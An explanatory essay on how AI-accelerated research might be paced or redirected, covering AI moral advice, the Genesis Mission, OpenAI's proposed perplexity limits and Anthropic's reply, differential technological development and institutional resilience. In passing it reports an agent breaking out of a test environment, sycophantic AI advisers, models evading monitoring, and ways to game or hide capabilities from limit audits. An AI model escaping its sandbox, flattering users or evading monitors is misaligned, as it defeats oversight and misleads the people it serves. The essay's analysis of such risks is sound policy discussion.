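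Someone who could assess each argument perfectly might still not know how to weigh the arguments against each other. Supporters and opponents of utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most wellbeing, agree that some objections to it are serious, but after two centuries they still disagree about whether it is right. An AI that could reliably expose bad arguments would help a minister or a judge, but it would not answer Dai's question about how anyone would recognise the right conclusion.

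Another reply is that companies will have to solve the problem for commercial reasons. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay observed that ordinary science also depends on this kind of work, such as asking whether an experiment measures what it is supposed to, so customers will pay for AI that does it well. But a confused scientific theory usually makes predictions that fail, and ethics lacks that safeguard. Commercial pressure has also not yet made AI reliable at everyday professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

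### Forecasting, debate and moral advice

It is easier to train AI in forecasting than in philosophy, because we eventually find out which forecasts were right. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that if an AI makes accurate forecasts and correctly answers hard questions that people can check, they might come to trust it on questions they can't check.

A tenfold speedup would make long-range judgement harder to test. A five-year forecast takes five years to score, however quickly the forecaster thinks, and those years would bring 50 years' worth of discovery. By then, the forecaster's record would come from a very different world. An AI could still answer thousands of questions about the next week or month and learn from the results, which would help a government during a crisis. Chen and colleagues suggest training models to predict whether an experiment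 will work before anyone spends money on it, and these predictions would also get quick feedback.

AI can also change people's minds. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, brief conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted for a couple of months. That is encouraging, because corrections often fail to shift beliefs that people care about. But someone spreading a false story could use the same ability to persuade, and governments and other groups already spend perhaps $10 billion a year on propaganda.

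People may protect themselves by ignoring anything an AI argues, including good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this may be the main danger with important new ideas. For example, AI might discover that a popular plan is a serious mistake, and nobody in power would listen.

AI could improve some collective decisions without persuading anyone. For example, two countries may fail to reach a deal because each would have to reveal a secret that weakens its position. They could give their secrets to AI negotiators that work out an agreement, report only its terms and delete everything else. The countries could do this without agreeing about ethics, though both would have to trust the AI.

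Opinions differ on how well AI reasons about morality. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, by a moral and political philosopher, cites models' performance across an enormous number of uses as evidence that they are extraordinarily capable at one kind of moral reasoning. In 2026 RIET Lab, a research group, gave twelve leading models a small test that required them to pick out the morally relevant facts of a situation, apply a moral theory and reach a verdict. Many scores were low, but follow-up experiments suggested that the way the test presented the tasks and the answer format it required caused much of the problem. Even a high score would leave Dai's problem unsolved, because a model could apply a theory correctly without knowing which theory to apply.

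### Which decisions can wait for better advice

If AI advice is likely to improve, people could put off hard decisions until it does. Some people who expect superintelligence think only alignment needs solving in advance, because an aligned superintelligence could solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, they see little point in spending years searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster. They also expect nanotechnology, the engineering of very small machines and materials, to arrive late enough that most preparation can wait.

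Some problems will arise before AI is wise enough to advise on them. A group might use AI much weaker than superintelligence to seize control of a country or an AI company. A wiser AI could not reverse this later, because the group would control that AI too.

Some opportunities will also close early. Governments are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant space agreement has stayed almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Treaties take years to negotiate. Politicians and company leaders usually stay in office for years, so the people who make decisions during a speedup may already have their jobs when it begins.

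Agreements to share power are easiest to reach while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of being first to build superintelligence, and the winner would control everything. They could agree that the winner will keep 80% and give the loser 20%. Both would probably value the first share of resources more than the last, so let the value of a share s be √s. Before the race, each country's expected value is

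with the deal: ½√0.8 + ½√0.2 ≈ 0.67

without it: ½√1 + ½√0 = 0.5

Both countries should therefore sign. Once one has won, though, keeping everything is worth 1 to it and sharing is worth about 0.89, so it no longer has a selfish reason to agree. It would also have a reason to break a deal it had already signed, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very difficult.

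People can sometimes gain time for a decision by making a smaller one first. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that people agree not to send probes to settle other star systems, at least for now. This would postpone the question of who should own the stars until people have better advice.

The drawback of deciding early is that people know less. A space treaty written in a hurry in 2027 might also last 60 years. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for measures that keep options open, such as limits on how much power one group can hold, and weaker for detailed rules about machines that do not exist yet. But if AI continues to improve faster at measurable tasks than at judgement, people will have to make more of these decisions before good advice is available.

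Leaders would also have to want good advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials often choose advisers for their loyalty and shared ideology rather than consulting impartial experts. They might choose AI advisers the same way, and a sycophantic one would tell them they were right. Sycophancy was also the failure that Chen's agents made the least progress on.

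## Proposals to limit the pace or redirect it

Even if good advice comes too late for many decisions, people can still try to influence the speed and order of discoveries. The US government wants to speed up research because it assumes that more discovery is generally good. OpenAI's leaders want limits on the most capable AI because they think speed is good only while people can monitor the systems. Supporters of differential progress care more about the order of discoveries than the overall pace. Others would focus on preparing institutions because they think institutions determine how quickly a new technology changes people's lives.

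### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy, which oversees the US national laboratories, leads it. *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) sets the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research within a decade.

That is far less than a tenfold speedup. If productivity grew steadily, it would rise by about 7% a year, and the decade would produce about as much discovery as 14 years at the old pace. A tenfold speedup would produce 100 years' worth. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sounded more ambitious when he told reporters that discovery would take days or even hours instead of years, according to Scientific American. The two statements are compatible, because if half the work on a project became 365 times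 faster and the other half stayed the same, the whole project would go only about twice as fast.

The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes a "closed-loop" AI platform that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and data. In a closed loop, an AI designs an experiment and uses the result to choose the next one. The executive order gave the Department of Energy 60 days to identify 20 important challenges, in areas such as fusion, the electricity grid and medicine, and 270 days to show that its plan could make progress on at least one.

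By November 2026, the Genesis Mission had 33 challenges and 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). Partners had provided $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing, and a new supercomputer, Lux, was running. In July, Washenko (2026) put the mission's size at $5 billion in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*.

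These figures count money, machines and projects, so they don't measure whether research has become more productive. In March the department offered $293 million and received more than 5,000 submissions, far more than it could fund generously. It could find out whether productivity has risen by comparing applicants who barely won funding with those who barely missed out, and counting how many of each group's results other laboratories confirmed and used.

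The mission will help most where it shortens the slowest steps. One project, GridFM 2.0, aims to simulate up to a billion scenarios for the electricity grid in 24 hours, but power companies will still need permits and workers to build new lines. Another, Prometheus, covers the licensing and construction of nuclear plants as well as their design, so it could remove more of the delay.

No other country has to agree to the Genesis Mission, which makes it easier to start than an international limit. If its assumption is wrong because science mainly lacks people to test and judge results, the spending will lengthen the backlog of results awaiting review. The mission may also take money from other research, though Darío Gil, who leads it, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If faster discovery makes the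 world more dangerous, people in countries that never agreed to the mission will share the risk. Because the mission also aims to strengthen national security, rival governments may respond by speeding up their own research.

### Altman and Brockman's limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue that keeping people in control is a reason both to build AI and to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability. They would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

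They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of words in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to word i before seeing it. In practice, models predict tokens rather than whole words. If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better model has a lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity instead, which they call the loss.

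Pachocki (2026) had argued for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He thinks most AI methods harness the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict a very large amount of text. He wants companies to agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour meets a specific standard.

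Perplexity doesn't show how far AI exceeds people, though. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that even fairly small models predicted text better than people. By this measure, AI overtook people years before it could do most of their work. Companies would need other tests to find out which abilities correspond to each level of perplexity.

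### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of shared measures, published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he thought a limit based on perplexity would have three drawbacks. He agreed that perplexity is useful for predicting how capable a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from text. One drawback is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing well.

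Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026):

| Model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

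Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but its abilities stay the same. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a very capable model that a company could build to never use the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any word containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite.

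An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a smaller one. If a company trained a model to give one word in a hundred a probability a thousand times too low, the model's perplexity would rise by only about 7%, which might be enough to hide a real improvement. Larsen and colleagues think auditors would need to read the company's training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring out hidden abilities.

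Kaplan also objects that limits on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make AI behave in ways people did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues think later training might be able to turn existing pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human. That researcher could then help build even more capable systems without breaking a limit on pretraining.

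Companies could also spend the waiting time inventing better training methods. If a limit stopped progress for a year and a company then caught up with the old trend in three months, it would make 15 months' worth of progress at five times the usual pace, just when haste might be most dangerous. Larsen and colleagues reply that the delay would still be worthwhile unless the later burst did more harm than the extra time did good. Companies might also lift the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues support the proposal but would prefer one that also restricted new training methods.

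Kaplan wants companies to track three other things: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The third is most relevant to a tenfold speedup, but it is hard to measure, as the differing accounts from OpenAI and Google DeepMind show.

Every company near the frontier, including those in rival countries, would eventually have to accept the limits. Altman and Brockman do not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Constantin reports that in September, after an agent broke out of a test environment, OpenAI suspended training and testing of its strongest models "at a real competitive cost". So a company can pause alone, but competition gives it a reason to keep the pause short. It would be better evidence that limits work if a company reached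 one, waited, and continued only after an outside auditor confirmed that its monitoring had improved.

If the extra time did not make AI safer, people would have given up benefits for nothing. In the earlier example of a treatment that saves 300,000 lives a year, a one-year delay would mean 300,000 more deaths. Limiting new AI models would usually do less harm than this suggests, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models and many treatments would be waiting for trials anyway. A limit based on a poor measure could also do harm by making people feel safe while AI became more dangerous.

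### Changing the order of discoveries

Bostrom proposed a more selective approach, differential technological development, in *Existential Risks* (2002). It means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. For example, he wanted defences against nanotechnology weapons to be ready before many countries or groups could build the weapons. Someone can support this approach even if they think every possible technology will be invented eventually, because the order in which technologies arrive still matters.

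Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, extended the idea beyond technology in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He feared that people would build very powerful tools before deciding how to use them well. He thought, as a rule of thumb with many exceptions, that faster technological progress might do more harm than good but that progress in social science was generally good. He also wanted more work on philosophy and on institutions that help people cooperate. He called this a positive-sum project because people with different values can all gain from avoiding a reckless race.

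*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turns the idea into advice for governments and research funders. The advice is to look for technologies that make another technology safer, defend people against it or replace it. For research on a dangerous virus, these might be a laboratory cabinet that prevents leaks, a vaccine, and a harmless virus that scientists can study instead. Funders can follow this advice without deciding whether science as a whole moves too fast.

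Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the idea a more optimistic form in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as better ventilation against airborne disease and more secure software. He prefers defences that do not give one government or company control over everyone else, since that power would be dangerous too. This rules out some protections that might work well, such as constant surveillance of every laboratory.

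Redirection would avoid much of the conflict between speed and safety. A faster vaccine factory, for example, would save lives in an ordinary epidemic as well as in an engineered one. It would also help protection keep up with technology, which in models of survival often determines whether faster progress is safe.

But Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* points out that if progress as a whole were harmful but some parts of it helped, the remaining parts would have to be more harmful than the average. Suppose each unit of progress does one unit of harm on average, but a fifth of progress does four units of good per unit. The other four-fifths must then do 2.25 units of harm per unit. So someone who thinks progress is harmful overall can't make an exception for medicine and safety research and treat everything else as roughly neutral.

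### Uses that nobody foresees

Funders may not know which discoveries will protect people. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike use for number theory. Armed forces now rely on it to protect their messages. Research can also help attackers and defenders at once. The attack on HAWK could have endangered users of the scheme, but it had none, so the attack helped people avoid a weak standard.

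Funders don't need perfect foresight, though. Suppose half of all projects are protective and do one unit of good each, while the other half are dangerous and do two units of harm each. A funder who chose at random would do an average of 0.5 units of harm per project. If 60% of the funder's choices were protective, the average would fall to 0.2 units of harm, and at 70% it would become 0.1 units of good. Some foresight is therefore better than none, but a funder who was right only 60% of the time would do better to fund none of these projects.

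The objection is strongest for basic research, which may have no use for decades. Hardy could not have picked out the parts of number theory that would matter to cryptography. The objection is much weaker for technologies that are nearly ready, because their uses are easier to foresee. Instructions for making a virus more contagious have obvious uses as a weapon, and an air filter has few. Differential progress therefore gives clearer guidance about what to build and publish than about which branch of mathematics to support.

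### When AI speeds up many fields at once

A general-purpose AI model that helps people design vaccines may also help them design viruses. A government can fund vaccine design, but it can't easily make the model better at designing vaccines without also making it better at designing viruses.

Suppose a tenth of research is protective. If AI makes all research ten times faster, there will still be nine times as much other research as protective research, and people will have less time to respond to each new danger. If funders raise the protective share to a fifth, the ratio falls to four to one. That is a large improvement, but people would have to move money and computing power deliberately. Otherwise, AI may speed up other research more than protective research, since much work on safety and ethics is hard to check.

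People can still influence who uses a general-purpose model and when. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack weeks before it told the public, which gave them a head start. A company can also train its model to refuse requests for help with weapons, or give trusted hospitals and software firms access before everyone else. These measures become weaker once somebody steals the model or releases a similar one that anyone can modify, so governments can also prepare by building things that take a long time however capable AI becomes, such as vaccine factories and stocks of protective equipment.

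Buterin doubted that defence would always be ready in time. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he suggested that countries prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two in an emergency. That would take far more agreement than funding a defence such as air filters, which anyone can do alone. Slowing a dangerous technology usually works only if nearly everyone who could develop it takes part.

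To find out whether redirection works, people could measure how quickly protection follows a new threat. They could track how long it takes to make enough vaccine for everyone, or how long organisations take to replace a broken cryptographic system. If these times fell faster than the time attackers needed to develop new threats, defence would be gaining. Counting safety papers would be a much worse measure, since AI can produce them whether or not anyone uses the results.

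If funders guess wrong, they may spend money on defences that nobody needs or delay research that would have saved lives. Spending on unneeded defences is often tolerable, since clean air and spare vaccine capacity have some use even if no engineered pandemic occurs. Delaying research can be serious and hard to notice, because nobody can identify the patients whom an abandoned discovery would have saved.

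### Preparing institutions

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) recommend reforming institutions, because they expect the speed at which AI affects people's lives to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's abilities. They consider society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They reject both defending the status quo and assuming that superintelligence will soon remake society. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence.

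The history of electric power shows why they might be right. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor often gained little. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory, which took decades. If AI follows the same pattern, a hospital will benefit only after it changes its jobs, records and rules. Society would then have longer to adapt than the pace of discovery suggests.

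They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with answers that people can verify and on open-ended ones. AI's success at proving theorems and its weaker performance at choosing what safety research to do fit this pattern. If they are right, a tenfold speedup in mathematics would not imply a similar one in government or medicine. But the chasm could close if researchers found a way to train AI on open-ended work, so it is a weak reason to delay preparing for more capable systems.

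In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued against relying on a policy of keeping powerful AI in a few hands. Such a policy can fail all at once if someone leaks a model, while many overlapping defences can still work if one fails. These defences include measures to stop attacks and measures to help people recover from them, such as backup copies of a hospital's records.

The autumn 2026 cyberattacks support this approach, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that good practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The attacks also show the approach's main weakness, which is that slow organisations delay AI's benefits more than its dangers, because criminals don't need to retrain thousands of staff or satisfy a regulator.

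Adaptation would require a very large number of people to change what they do, although it does not require a treaty or an agreement between AI companies. If a country had 50,000 organisations with sensitive records and 95% of them adopted better protection, attackers would still have 2,500 easier targets. Courts, schools and regulators would each need their own reforms, and many would have to make them while AI was already adding to their work.

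Practical tests could show whether these reforms help. A hospital could switch off its computers for a day and measure how long it takes to restore normal care. A national agency could check whether successful breaches fall even as attempted attacks rise. But a country could do well on all such tests and still be unprepared for dangers that nobody has met before, such as AI that its operators could no longer control.

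Better security and more capable public services will be worth having even if AI improves more slowly than people expect. But if it improves much faster than institutions can adapt, reform alone may come too late, and governments that relied on reform may have lost the chance to agree on limits. A hospital can use backup records to recover from an attack, but no institution could recover from human extinction, and a permanent dictatorship would control the institutions meant to resist it.
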